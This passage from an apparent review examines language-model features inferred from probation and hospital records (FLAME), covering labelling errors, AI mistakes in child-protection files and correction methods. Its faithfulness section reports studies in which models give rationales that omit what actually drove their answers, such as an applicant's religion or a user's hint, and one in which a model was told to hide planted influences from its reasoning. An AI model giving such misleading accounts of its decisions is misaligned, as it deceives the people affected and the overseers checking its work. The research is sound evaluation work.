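| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A false positive here is a note that the model linked to the plan but the human reader did not. In cases lasting 233 to 387 days, the model made this mistake on nearly half of the irrelevant notes. It did slightly better on the longest cases, but its performance in both longer bands was clearly worse than in the two shorter ones.

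Moon and colleagues traced many of the errors to specific causes:

- Some activities used ordinary words with a professional meaning. When a plan called for a "safety plan" or a stronger "support system", the model accepted almost any mention of safety or support.
- The researchers had removed names to protect the families. If an activity was meant for the father, the model would accept a note about anyone doing it, while a human reader could often work out the right person from pronouns and context.
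- Local knowledge was missing. One note recorded that a woman was in hospital, identified only by its acronym, and had been put on a "Form 1", which in Ontario authorises a psychiatric assessment. The model failed to connect this with an activity about mental health services.

Longer cases were harder to label because circumstances changed after the plan was written. A plan might aim to improve communication between a parent and child, but the parent would later be under house arrest and unable to visit. The notes filled up with court dates, access visits and referrals, which the model often labelled as work on the original activities. The proportion of notes that actually related to the plan fell in the second half of the longest cases.

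Some notes had no clear answer even for professionals. In one case, the plan said the agency would help separated parents work with a family mediator. The parents were in conflict, so the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them. The researchers' colleagues at the agency explained that management might consider this outside the plan, while frontline staff might count it as part of the job. Some of the disagreement between the model and the human labels may therefore be over notes on which two caseworkers would also have disagreed.

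These errors would distort any feature built from the labels. Suppose an agency calculates the share of each family's notes that show work on the plan, and the true share is 50% for two families. At the error rates in the table, the calculated share would be about 57% for the first family if its case is in the shortest band, and 66% for the second if its case is in the 233-to-387-day band. The second family would appear more engaged with its plan only because its case was longer and harder to read, and a downstream model could learn from this false difference.

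Llama 3.1 was a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably interpret more of the terminology correctly. Moon and colleagues also expect better prompts or reference material to help. But a stronger model still couldn't recover a deleted name, or detect that a plan was out of date unless the notes made it clear. It might answer "unclear" more often, although the yes-or-no prompt did not offer that option.

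Language models do better when the text states the answer explicitly. Elyazori and colleagues' T5 model, for example, was most accurate on supervision conditions that officers worded predictably. Perron and colleagues, whom Moon's team cites, have also evaluated local models for extracting case factors from child-welfare records. Such work supports using a model to find a recorded drug condition or a missed appointment, but gives much less support for using it to decide what the missed appointment means.

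### Errors already in casework files

Language models have already put false inferences into official documents. The best-documented case is in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria. The worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child.

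The report first described how the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. Later, it listed the same doll among the family's strengths, as evidence that the parents provided "age-appropriate toys" and supported the child's development. It is usually harmless to assume that parents who provide toys are supporting their child, but here the assumption made a sign of danger seem reassuring, and the fact that should have prevented this was in the same document. A keyword check would have passed the report because both passages mentioned the doll.

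The worker told the department that they routinely checked and edited ChatGPT's text. The team manager also reviewed and approved the report. About a week after the report went to court, a departmental lawyer read it before a further hearing, noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment, and reported the problems. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the error had not changed any decision by the court or the child-protection service.

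The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use, such as American spelling or unusually glowing descriptions of parents. How many of the 100 contained errors is unknown. Reviewers often couldn't tell whether poor content came from ChatGPT or from poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed. They judged that in no other case was the risk assessment affected as seriously as in the one involving the doll. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child-protection staff until 5 November 2026.

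That worker was using a general chatbot without clear rules. Many British social workers now use approved tools that record a conversation and write it up, and one such tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025, according to Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI. The institute conducted 39 interviews about these tools, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, presented the results in February 2026 at a webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

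One social worker noticed and deleted a tool's statement that a client showed signs of suicidal ideation, a subject that had not come up in the conversation. Other people described mistakes that were left in. In Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an interviewee describes a child's file that contained wrong names and somebody's remarks about their cat because a colleague had not proofread it properly. Bruff also mentioned records that dwelt on the weather or pets when the social worker wanted them to focus on how the parents' arguments were distressing a child.

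Some social workers told the institute that they checked each document line by line, which could use up all the time the tool had saved, while others spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors. None thought errors were getting into their own records, but several had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work. Parker notes that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to spot than a plainly false statement, because each summary might look reasonable on its own.

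Nobody knows how common these errors are, because local authorities have mostly evaluated the tools by how much time they save, and the interviews were too few to yield a rate. It is also unclear whether social workers' own notes were more accurate. Parker accepts that, with responsible use, the tools may match or beat the notes of an overstretched social worker. At the CELCIS webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, reported that records there had become more detailed and accurate since staff began using one, and that staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week. His department requires staff to edit every note and take responsibility for it. The best way to settle the matter would be an independent comparison of AI-written notes and social workers' own notes against recordings of the same meetings.

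The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, a notice about the Ada Lovelace research, describes the findings as having "many resonances with probation". The same concern about what enters the file applies to Justice Transcribe, which summarises meetings for probation officers in England and Wales. If the false statement about suicidal ideation had stayed in the record, a later tool could have extracted it accurately, and a reviewer checking the extracted statement against the note would have found that they matched. A language model inferring the person's needs would then have treated it as evidence. Only someone who had attended the meeting or could listen to a recording of it could have told that the statement was false.

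## Whether the stated reasons produced the result

A language model's rationale can be true at every step and still not be the reason for its answer. Suppose a model recommends substance abuse treatment for a man and cites his heroin use. His record confirms the heroin use, so a reviewer who checks the steps will find nothing wrong. But if the model would recommend treatment for nearly everyone in his county, whatever drugs they use, then his heroin use did not produce the recommendation, even though it would have been a good reason for it.

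Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what determined the model's output, whether or not the rationale is true. For example, if a model recommends mentoring because it wrongly inferred that a client is isolated, and gives isolation as its reason, the rationale is faithful but mistaken. A reviewer can check whether a stated reason is true by comparing it with the file or asking the client, but checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

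### How to test a rationale

The standard tests change the input and check whether the output changes. One test alters a fact that the rationale cites. In the version described in *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be more consistent with themselves, the tester changes the factors in the prompt that were decisive according to the model's reasoning, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implied. The opposite test alters a fact that the rationale doesn't cite. If the output changes, the rationale leaves out something that influenced the output.

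The hypothetical client in Li and colleagues' paper can serve as an example. His rationale ties substance abuse treatment to low socioeconomic status, which it infers from his part-time job and limited schooling. Suppose his record also shows that a judge referred him to the programme, which the rationale doesn't mention. A tester runs FLAME 100 times on each version of his record, since the same prompt can produce different answers. These results are invented:

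| Change to the record | Runs that recommend treatment |
|---|---|
| None | 90 of 100 |
| Full-time job and high school diploma | 88 of 100 |
| No drug use | 20 of 100 |
| Referral by a public defender instead of a judge | 70 of 100 |

The stated reason made almost no difference here, and the gap of two runs could easily be chance. Heroin use had the largest effect, so the recommendation is more sensible than the rationale. The source of the referral also had an effect, which nobody could have learned from the rationale. In the real Illinois data, judges made 91.3% of referrals in Peoria County, while public defenders made 75.3% in Will County. A model influenced by who made the referral would be responding partly to the county.

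FLAME writes a profile before it infers any needs, so the tester must rerun the whole process from the altered record. Otherwise the old profile would still describe the man as having low socioeconomic status. FLAME also has to choose exactly three programmes. Adding a diploma to the man's record removes the main reason for the education programme and frees one of the three places, so FLAME could choose treatment more often even if the model did not link schooling to drugs.

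A cited fact can also influence the model's recommendation even if removing that fact alone changes nothing. If a record lists both heroin use and a drug offence, either might be enough for the model to recommend treatment, so the tester would need to remove both to see the effect.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, combine the two tests into one score. For each fact in a question, they have another language model write versions with the fact changed or removed, then measure the causal effect (CE):

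CE = the average, over the altered versions, of D(answers to the altered version ‖ answers to the original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of the model's explanations that present the fact as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across all the facts in the question. It is 1 if EE increases linearly with CE, and negative if the explanations tend to cite the facts that matter least.

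One of the questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model must say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined.

| Fact | Effect on GPT-4o's answer (CE) | Share of explanations citing it (EE) |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
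| The men's wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's faithfulness score for this question was −0.34, although the 90% interval ran from −0.92 to 0.28. When the question left out the men's wealth, the model often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had made it cautious about questions that mention social identity. This influence therefore made the answer fairer, but the explanation left it out.

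The three models tested scored between 0.56 and 0.75 across 30 questions of this kind, and between 0.30 and 0.50 on 30 medical questions. In one medical case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never cited the patient's mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answer, but nearly always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect. The intervals were wide, and newer models have replaced all three.

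It is also possible to leave the input alone and edit the rationale. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step with a false statement and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here q is the question, a the answer, r the original rationale and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the rationale with step i replaced. A result near zero suggests that the answer did not depend on that step.

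### Measurements from 2026

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences on language models' decisions that the models' stated reasons rarely mentioned. Seven models decided who should get a job interview, a loan or a university place. Another model suggested attributes that might affect the decisions and wrote paired versions of each application that differed in one attribute. The researchers counted an attribute as a hidden influence if it significantly shifted the decisions and the stated reasons mentioned it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

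In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Both rationales discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but it was an insurmountable problem in one and was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Either rationale would have looked like ordinary financial reasoning on its own. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

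Arcuschin and colleagues found hidden influences that shifted approval rates by between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, so most applicants would have received the same decision without them. Some of these influences were unrelated to demographics. Two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones. A similar effect in probation could make the needs a model infers depend on how an officer writes.

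The researchers also planted influences in one model and told it to keep some of them out of its reasoning. Their method found 85% of the concealed influences and correctly excluded all the openly stated ones. The method can still miss influences that nobody thinks to test, and changing one attribute without altering anything else is difficult. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes.

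Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out a long working text before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 of them, all with publicly available weights, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Young added hints that pointed to an answer, such as the user's own suggestion. When a hint changed a model's choice, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The measurement is uncertain, since Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

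Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion at an average rate of 53.9%. Case files often contain an earlier officer's opinion, which could have a similar effect. A model might adopt that opinion and justify it with other facts from the file, so the next officer would mistake the model's answer for independent support.

Models often acknowledge a hint in the working text and then omit it from the explanation given with the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found this in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In another 11.8%, neither text acknowledged the hint. An agency that kept only the final explanation would therefore lose much of the evidence about what influenced the model.

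*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) edited the reasoning instead of the question. It inserted a flawed argument into the working text of 12 reasoning models and let each model continue. An output counted as faithful only if the inserted argument affected the model's reasoning or answer, and the model either kept its reasoning and answer consistent or explained any change of position. 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. A typical failure was a silent correction, where the model followed the flawed argument but gave a different answer without explaining why.

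That figure may overstate the problem, because a model that openly rejected the flawed argument and kept its original answer would also not count as faithful. On legal questions, 70.2% of outputs were faithful, compared with 28.1% in mathematics and 24.2% in coding. The legal questions came from a multiple-choice exam benchmark, so they are a poor guide to performance on case files, and faithfulness on them ranged from 39.6% to 91.0% across models. Han and colleagues found almost no relationship between accuracy and faithfulness after accounting for model and task, so an agency can't infer one from the other.

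*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined models' internal computations and found that concepts that helped cause an answer did not always appear in the written reasoning. This agrees with the results of tests that change only the text. These studies used different tasks and definitions, so their percentages don't give a general rate of unfaithful reasoning. None measured how faithful rationales about needs in probation are.

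### Parole hearings and violence risk

The closest evidence comes from parole. Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, prompted seven language models to assess the risk of rearrest from 113 parole hearing transcripts. They compared the predictions with those of a machine-learning model trained on 91 administrative variables from 4,000 cases. GPT-5 made better predictions than this baseline without having been trained to predict arrests. But its written justifications did not reliably show why it rated people as it did.

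The paper is forthcoming, and its abstract does not describe how the researchers tested the justifications. It also gives no accuracy figures, so the size of GPT-5's advantage is unclear. The sample of 113 people is small. If a model classified 70% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error would be about eight percentage points in either direction. Comparing seven models also made it more likely that one would beat the baseline by luck.

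GPT-5 and the baseline used different information. A transcript can contain details that administrative variables leave out, so GPT-5 may have done better because it had better evidence. Therapy messages improved predictions in a similar way in a study by Nath and colleagues. To separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the model, researchers would need to give a conventional classifier features from the same transcripts.

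Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5 could predict rearrest fairly well and still give unreliable reasons. This casts doubt on the value of case-level justifications, which they present as something language models can offer and actuarial methods cannot. The study doesn't test inferred features, because GPT-5 produced risk predictions directly.

Farber compared language models with criminologists, both using the HCR-20 V3, a structured guide to assessing violence risk through a person's history, current clinical state and future management. The models gave higher ratings and often recommended more intensive management. They stressed history, while the criminologists stressed recent improvement.

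The models' written emphasis on history doesn't establish that history caused their higher ratings. A researcher could check by removing the recent improvement from a case report and having the models rate it again. If the ratings stayed the same, the improvement probably had little effect on them. The same experiment is harder with criminologists, who may remember the original report.

### Reasons written for a known answer

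FLAME's training for the risk task makes it more likely that its stated reasons don't reflect how it reached a score, because Li and colleagues had a language model write the training examples to fit recorded risk scores. The template for those examples is loose enough to allow many different totals for the same case.

For the hypothetical client, the template adds one point for unstable employment, one for financial difficulty, two for leaving school before tenth grade, two for a heroin problem, one for a high-crime neighbourhood and 0.3 for being male. Starting from zero, the total is 7.3 out of 10, in the "high" band. If the recorded score were 8.5, the model could add a point for social isolation and the remaining 0.2 under the instruction "Adjust score if needed", which appears in four of the eight items. If the recorded score were 5, it could treat his part-time job as stable, score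 him as having no financial difficulty and adjust for the remaining 0.3. A reviewer might find all three versions reasonable.

The recorded score may also depend on information that the language model doesn't have. An assessor might have rated the man very high risk because his closest friends were committing burglaries with him. If the table contained nothing about his friends, the model would have to justify the same score with his schooling, job and neighbourhood, and the training example would give the wrong reasons for a correct score.

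When the fine-tuned model assesses a new client, it no longer receives the score. It might work through the items and derive the total from them, or it might have learned to predict the score from the whole profile and write items that fit. Li and colleagues' checks of keywords and accuracy can't distinguish between these possibilities. One could test this directly by changing one item in a partly written rationale, for example by removing the two points for schooling, and checking whether the final score falls. The LSI-R avoids this problem because its total is the sum of its items, apart from any override.

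The supports task has no recorded answer, so FLAME's training examples for it were not written to fit one. The rationales in those examples could still omit influences, as the 2026 studies found elsewhere. Li and colleagues searched FLAME's reasoning for racial terms and found none, which they took as evidence against explicit racial bias. A text search can find only the influences the model wrote down. To detect an unstated influence of race, they would need to change a client's recorded race and run the model again.

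### Do the reasons need to be faithful?

People's stated reasons may also be incomplete or thought of after the decision. A Stanford dissertation by Hong, based on transcripts of 35,105 parole hearings in California, describes parole boards' decision processes as poorly documented and largely hidden from public scrutiny. Wang (2025), in *Parole in Perspective*, notes that boards may deny parole for reasons that are unclear or unrelated to whether someone is ready to go home. It would therefore be unfair to compare language models with an imaginary official who always knows and states the real reasons for a decision.

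It is easier to test whether stated reasons produced the result when the decision comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. In an afternoon, a tester can run the same case through a model 100 times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a parole board. That is a reason to run the tests, but it doesn't make an untested rationale more trustworthy. An unstated influence in a single model can also affect every client in a state, while one officer's unstated preferences affect only that officer's cases.

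A feature can also be useful even if the rationale given for it is unfaithful. The downstream model receives only the label "substance abuse treatment", not the paragraph explaining it. If the label improves predictions on new cases, the improvement is real whatever produced the label. This is a good defence of the feature when an agency wants only a prediction, such as how many people will complete the programme next year. Even then, if the label depends partly on who referred the client and the rationale doesn't mention this, a later change in referral practice could alter the predictions although the clients were no different.

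The reply fails when someone uses the rationale to explain a decision to the person affected. Suppose a case manager tells the man in the invented test that he must attend treatment because of his job and schooling. He finds full-time work, earns a diploma and asks for a review, but FLAME still recommends treatment in 88 runs out of 100. He has acted on a reason that made almost no difference to the recommendation, and he never had a chance to object to the referral's influence. If he had a legal right to an explanation, this one would not have helped him challenge the decision. It would also mislead a case manager who was deciding whether to override the recommendation.

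Even a faithful rationale would explain only why FLAME inferred that the man needed treatment. The downstream model combines that label with his other data, and the label might make a prediction that he will fail the programme more likely. FLAME writes the rationale before the downstream model makes its prediction, so the man would need a separate explanation of why the model predicted failure.

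## What a gain in accuracy says about the inferred feature

An agency might distrust FLAME's rationales and still keep its features because they improve predictions. Li and colleagues go further, arguing that if added features significantly improve a classifier's predictions, this is "strong evidence that the inferred latent features are meaningful". Their 2026 version repeats the argument, which matters a lot because the Illinois data contain no record of each client's needs against which to check the features.

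### What FLAME improved

For the supports task, the researchers trained each classifier twice, once on the recorded fields alone and once with the three inferred columns added. They ran a similar test on MIMIC, a database of de-identified hospital records, where the classifiers predicted where patients would go after discharge and FLAME inferred how much social support each patient would have. Each cell shows the result without the inferred features, then with them.

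| Classifier | Programme outcome (AUC) | Programme outcome (F1) | Hospital discharge (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70% → 85% | 70% → 75% | 65.22% → 71.22% |
| Neural network | 81% → 88% | 70% → 73% | 63.19% → 74.40% |
| Random forest | 83% → 90% | 70% → 75% | 65.11% → 75.31% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 84% → 92% | 71% → 77% | 64.84% → 75.56% |

Each figure averages five runs, with a standard deviation of one or two points, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the larger gains. The three support columns were also among the inputs that mattered most to the outcome predictions.

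The hospital result is harder to interpret. The records list 19.62% of patients as having died, and support after discharge does not apply to them. The 2024 paper reports the hospital figures as accuracy, but Li and colleagues report the same numbers as AUC in 2026. Both versions state an average improvement of 8.64%, but the four accuracy gains in the table average 9.5 points.

In the risk task, the researchers could compare FLAME's answers with recorded risk levels. These are the F1 scores:

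| Recorded risk level | Best conventional classifier | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 54% | 57% | 69% |
| High | 69% | 70% | 81% |
| Very high | 20% | 38% | 81% |

The training data had only 371 very-high-risk cases, and the conventional classifiers often mislabelled very-high-risk people as high risk. The fine-tuned model got 75% of risk levels right. With prompts alone, GPT-4 got 55% right from a task description, 60% with one worked example and 40% with three. Li and colleagues suspect that the model lost information in the longer three-example prompt.

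### Why an extra column can help or hurt

Li and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that adding a feature can make predictions worse. The proof uses logistic regression with a yes-or-no outcome, where the model gives each person a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x + β₂z))

Here x is a recorded feature, z is the added feature, and each β is a weight. The penalty for each person, called the log-loss, is −log p if the outcome happened and −log(1 − p) if it did not. Training finds the weights that give the lowest average penalty.

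Adding z can never worsen the best fit on the training data, because setting β₂ to zero removes z from the model. But it can worsen predictions on new data, because even if z is noise, chance patterns in the training data will usually give it a nonzero weight. Suppose a woman who will complete the programme has a predicted 0.6 probability of completing it without z, and the noise lowers this to 0.5. Her log-loss rises from 0.51 to 0.69.

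This is a good reason to test on held-out cases, as the researchers did, and a gain on those cases suggests that the new columns are more than noise. But the lemma establishes only that a useless feature can harm predictions, not that a feature that improves them is true of the person. "Informative" in the lemma means informative about the outcome, and a feature can be informative about the outcome even if its name misdescribes what it measures.

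### Where the extra accuracy can come from

Since Z = g(X), anyone who knows a client's record, X, and the function g already knows the inferred need, Z. This means that

P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X)

Given the record, the need inferred by the language model doesn't change the probability of any outcome. This holds even if the model's output varies randomly, because that variation is unrelated to the client. With unlimited past cases and a flexible enough classifier, adding the inferred need would not improve accuracy.

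Real agencies have few past cases, so Z can still help by putting X into a more convenient form. In a hypothetical programme, clients with a job complete it only if they live alone, and clients without a job complete it only if they live with family. If all four combinations are equally common, a logistic regression on the two fields does no better than chance. Adding a column for "has a job or lives with family, but not both" makes its predictions perfect, although the column contains no new information. A decision tree could learn the same rule from the original fields.

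The Illinois results partly fit this explanation. Logistic regression, the least flexible classifier, gained 15 points of AUC, which brought it about level with gradient-boosted trees that had no inferred features. But the trees also improved, by eight points, when given those features, and in the hospital task logistic regression gained the least.

The gain in accuracy may also come from outside knowledge, which is part of g. When Li and colleagues removed the public data about neighbourhoods, the model became significantly worse at producing useful features. Some of the gain may therefore come from census figures that an analyst could have given the classifier directly as ordinary columns. The 2024 paper does not report a comparison with a classifier given those columns.

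Other research supports the idea that language models bring useful knowledge to tables of data. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary, *Evaluating LLMs as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested 16 models on predictions from US census records. Without training on the task, the models produced risk scores with high predictive signal, but the probabilities were badly calibrated, and models tuned to follow instructions were overconfident. *Tabular Feature Discovery With Reasoning Type Exploration* (2025) found that a basic method of generating features helped more on datasets the language model already knew well. Guidance on how to reason added most on the less familiar datasets, so recall does not fully explain the gains.

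A model may also have memorised a public dataset. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) tests for this by asking the model to fill in individual cells, and classes a dataset as leaked if the model beats random guessing by more than 20 percentage points. *LLM-FE* (2025) still found modest gains from generated features on datasets the model could not have seen in training. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the Illinois results, because a partner agency supplied the records privately. The cell test would be more useful for MIMIC, which many researchers use.

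### Looking for leakage

Leakage occurs when a model uses information that an agency would not have at the time of the decision, or when answers from the test cases get into training. In *Combining Machine Learning and Queueing Theory for Data-driven Incarceration-Diversion Program Management* (2024), Li, Castellanos and colleagues used data from Illinois diversion programmes to plan staffing. They point out that nobody knows a client's outcome at entry, so their system has to predict it.

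The appendix to the 2024 FLAME paper lists several variables that nobody could know at entry either, including whether the client received sanctions and the final phase the client reached. The paper does not state which variables the classifiers or the language model received, so we cannot tell whether these were among them. If both versions of a classifier had them, both would look too accurate, but the gain from the inferred columns could still be real. If only the language model had them, the inferred columns could pass the information on to the classifier and create a false gain. Rerunning the experiment with only the fields known at entry would show whether the gain remains without these variables.

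The baseline for the comparison also needs explaining. In the staffing paper, gradient-boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.718 and an F1 of 0.526. In the FLAME paper, the same type of classifier reached 0.84 and 0.71 before the researchers added any inferred features. That 12-point difference in AUC is larger than the eight-point gain from adding the inferred needs. Different fields, data cleaning or test cases could account for it, but the 2024 FLAME paper does not discuss it.

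It is similarly unclear whether the 3,000 training rationales include test clients, because Li and colleagues write only that they sampled clients "from the dataset". For the risk task, each rationale included the recorded score, so the model would have seen the scores of any test clients among them before it was tested. The staffing data cover 2,497 people in four counties, and FLAME's appendix describes the same four counties. If the people are also the same, some must appear in more than one rationale, which is harmless as long as they all belong to the 80% of cases used for training.

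### The recorded risk level as an answer key

Li and colleagues attribute the conventional classifiers' poor results on the risk task to weak correlations between the recorded fields and the risk level. This can't be the full explanation, because FLAME used the same records. If the records contained little information about risk levels, FLAME could not have done well either, unless it also had information from another source.

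The researchers wrote the rationales using published guidance on the LSI-R and a codebook from their partner agency that explained how to calculate risk. The language model therefore learned from examples that followed the scoring rules, while the classifiers had to infer the rules from past cases, only 371 of which were at the highest level. A fairer test would give the classifiers the total score from those rules as an input. If they were then equally accurate, the codebook would explain the language model's advantage.

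The recorded level is also the output of another instrument, which has its own errors. Matching it shows that GPT-3.5 can imitate an assessment, but does not show that it can accurately estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. The match is also only weak evidence about how well the model infers "supports likely needed", which has no scoring formula or recorded answer.

### What it would take to measure a need

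Construct validity is the degree to which a variable measures what it is named for. Accuracy can't establish this, because a classifier's predictions depend on the values in a column, not on its name. If someone swapped the words "education" and "anger management" throughout FLAME's output, the predictions would be just as accurate.

In the Illinois data, an inferred label could improve prediction merely by standing in for a person's county. The records show no home for 70.2% of clients in Peoria County, compared with 5.9% in DuPage and 23.9% in Cook. FLAME's template recommends mental health treatment for people with unstable living conditions, so the model might recommend it for most people in Peoria. About 47% of Peoria participants did not complete the programme, compared with 9% to 20% in the other three counties. The label "needs mental health treatment" could then help to predict non-completion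 by identifying people from Peoria. County is already a recorded field, so the label would add no information, but it could still rank as an important feature.

To test "needs substance abuse treatment" properly, researchers would first have to define need. If it means, for example, that a person meets the clinical criteria for a disorder, trained assessors could interview a random sample of clients without seeing FLAME's labels, and the researchers could compare the labels with the interview results. The labels should match those results more closely than a simple rule such as "uses heroin" does. They should also track drug problems more closely than they track poverty or county.

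Need could instead mean that the person would do better with treatment than without it. An interview can't fully establish that, so researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not receive treatment, ideally after assigning places at random.

The expert ratings in the 2026 FLAME paper are weaker evidence because the raters could judge only whether the reasoning was plausible. Six criminal justice experts and two students rated 50 rationales and gave them an average of 4.48 out of 5 for correctness, defined as leading to a valid and reasonable inference. In a second test, raters mistook 75% of the human-written rationales for FLAME's and 60% of FLAME's for human-written ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the raters struggled to tell them apart. But guessing would have produced error rates of about 50%, so the raters may have noticed a real difference and misread it.

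### How wrong labels distort later estimates

A classifier can predict well even when some labels are wrong, because it learns how outcomes relate to the labels it is given, including the errors. The errors become a problem when an agency treats the labels as facts about its clients and uses them to count how many need treatment, or to study how that need affects outcomes.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 clients need treatment. The language model misses 30% of them and wrongly labels 10% of the others as needing it. In this invented example, the errors are unrelated to the outcome.

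| | People | Programme revoked | Revocation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly need treatment | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Truly do not | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| Labelled as needing treatment | 280 | 98 | 35% |
| Labelled as not needing it | 720 | 162 | 22.5% |

The true gap in revocation rates between people who need treatment and people who don't is 20 points, but the gap between those labelled as needing it and everyone else is 12.5. The labelled group includes 70 people who don't need treatment, and the other group includes 90 who do, so the two groups' rates are closer together than they would be with correct labels. An agency could conclude that treatment matters less than it does.

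Errors can also exaggerate the gap. For example, the model may read notes that officers wrote after a client broke the rules, and those notes may make it more likely to infer a drug problem. If half of the 70 wrongly labelled people had their programme revoked, instead of a fifth, the measured gap would be about 23 points. The agency could not tell from a single accuracy figure for the labels whether its estimate was too large or too small.

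Misses and false positives can matter to very different degrees. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines job postings a language model had labelled. Correcting the postings the model had missed removed all the bias from the estimate, while correcting the false positives removed none. Misses are also harder to find, because they are scattered through the much larger unlabelled group.

### Correcting estimates with expert assessments

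The standard remedy is to have experts label a random sample and use it to measure the language model's errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple version, known as prediction-powered inference:

corrected share = p̂ − (1/m) × Σ(Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the share of all cases that the model labels positive, m is the number of cases in the expert sample, Ŷⱼ is the model's label for case j (1 or 0), and Yⱼ is the expert's. Suppose the model labels 28% of 1,000 clients as needing treatment. Assessors interview another 200 randomly chosen clients and find that 60 need it. The model labels 56 of those 200 as needing it. Its average error is (56 − 60)/200, or −2 percentage points, so the corrected share is 28% + 2% = 30%.

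The correction does not always add much precision. At the error rates in this example, the corrected share has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of 3.2 points, about the same as the 200 interviews would give alone. If the model made each type of error only 5% of the time, the standard error would fall to 2.2 points. For more complicated estimates, *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) notes that there is no formula for determining when correction is better than collecting more expert labels.

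*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that correcting only the wrong labels in an agency's expert-reviewed sample can leave bias, because the model's errors remain in all the other cases. A better option is design-based supervised learning, which uses the sample to correct the estimate for everyone. It works even when the model is badly biased, provided that every case had a known, nonzero chance of expert review. An agency that interviewed only the clients labelled as needing treatment would break this condition and never find those wrongly labelled as not needing it.

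*Optimal Causal Annotations* (Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou, 2026) applied these ideas to case notes from Breaking Ground, a nonprofit that sends outreach workers to homeless people in New York. The researchers and outreach staff designed a scale from −1 to 4 for progress towards a housing application, and 12 social work students labelled a sample of notes. On 379 test notes, an untuned Gemma model with 12 billion parameters scored progress 0.29 points too low on average, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored it 0.25 too low. Fine-tuning the Gemma model on the students' labels cut its average error to 0.03, a larger improvement than using the bigger model gave.

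Nwankwo and colleagues also worked out which cases experts should label when the aim is to estimate the effect of outreach. Their method is more likely to select clients for review if their outcomes are hard to predict or if they received an unusual amount of outreach for someone like them. On housing outcomes from the same nonprofit, it needed 43% to 91% fewer labels than simple random sampling for equally precise estimates. The advantage largely disappeared when they treated outreach as a number of contacts instead of two categories. Their test on the progress scale treated the fine-tuned model's labels as correct, because experts could not read hundreds of thousands of notes.

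That study corrects errors in an outcome, whereas FLAME's labels are inputs. For inputs, *Who Is the Regression About?* shows that a simple random sample can be inefficient. When 13% of cases are truly positive and the model misses 55% of those, a random sample of 250 contains only about 18 misses, and the precision of the correction depends on them. In the recommended audit, reviewers who don't know the outcomes check labelled and unlabelled cases separately within subgroups. In probation, an assessor who knew that a man's programme had been revoked might be more likely to decide that he had needed treatment.

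*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping the language model's probabilities, instead of only its top answer, can affect the precision of the corrected estimate. FLAME passes on the names of three programmes without probabilities.

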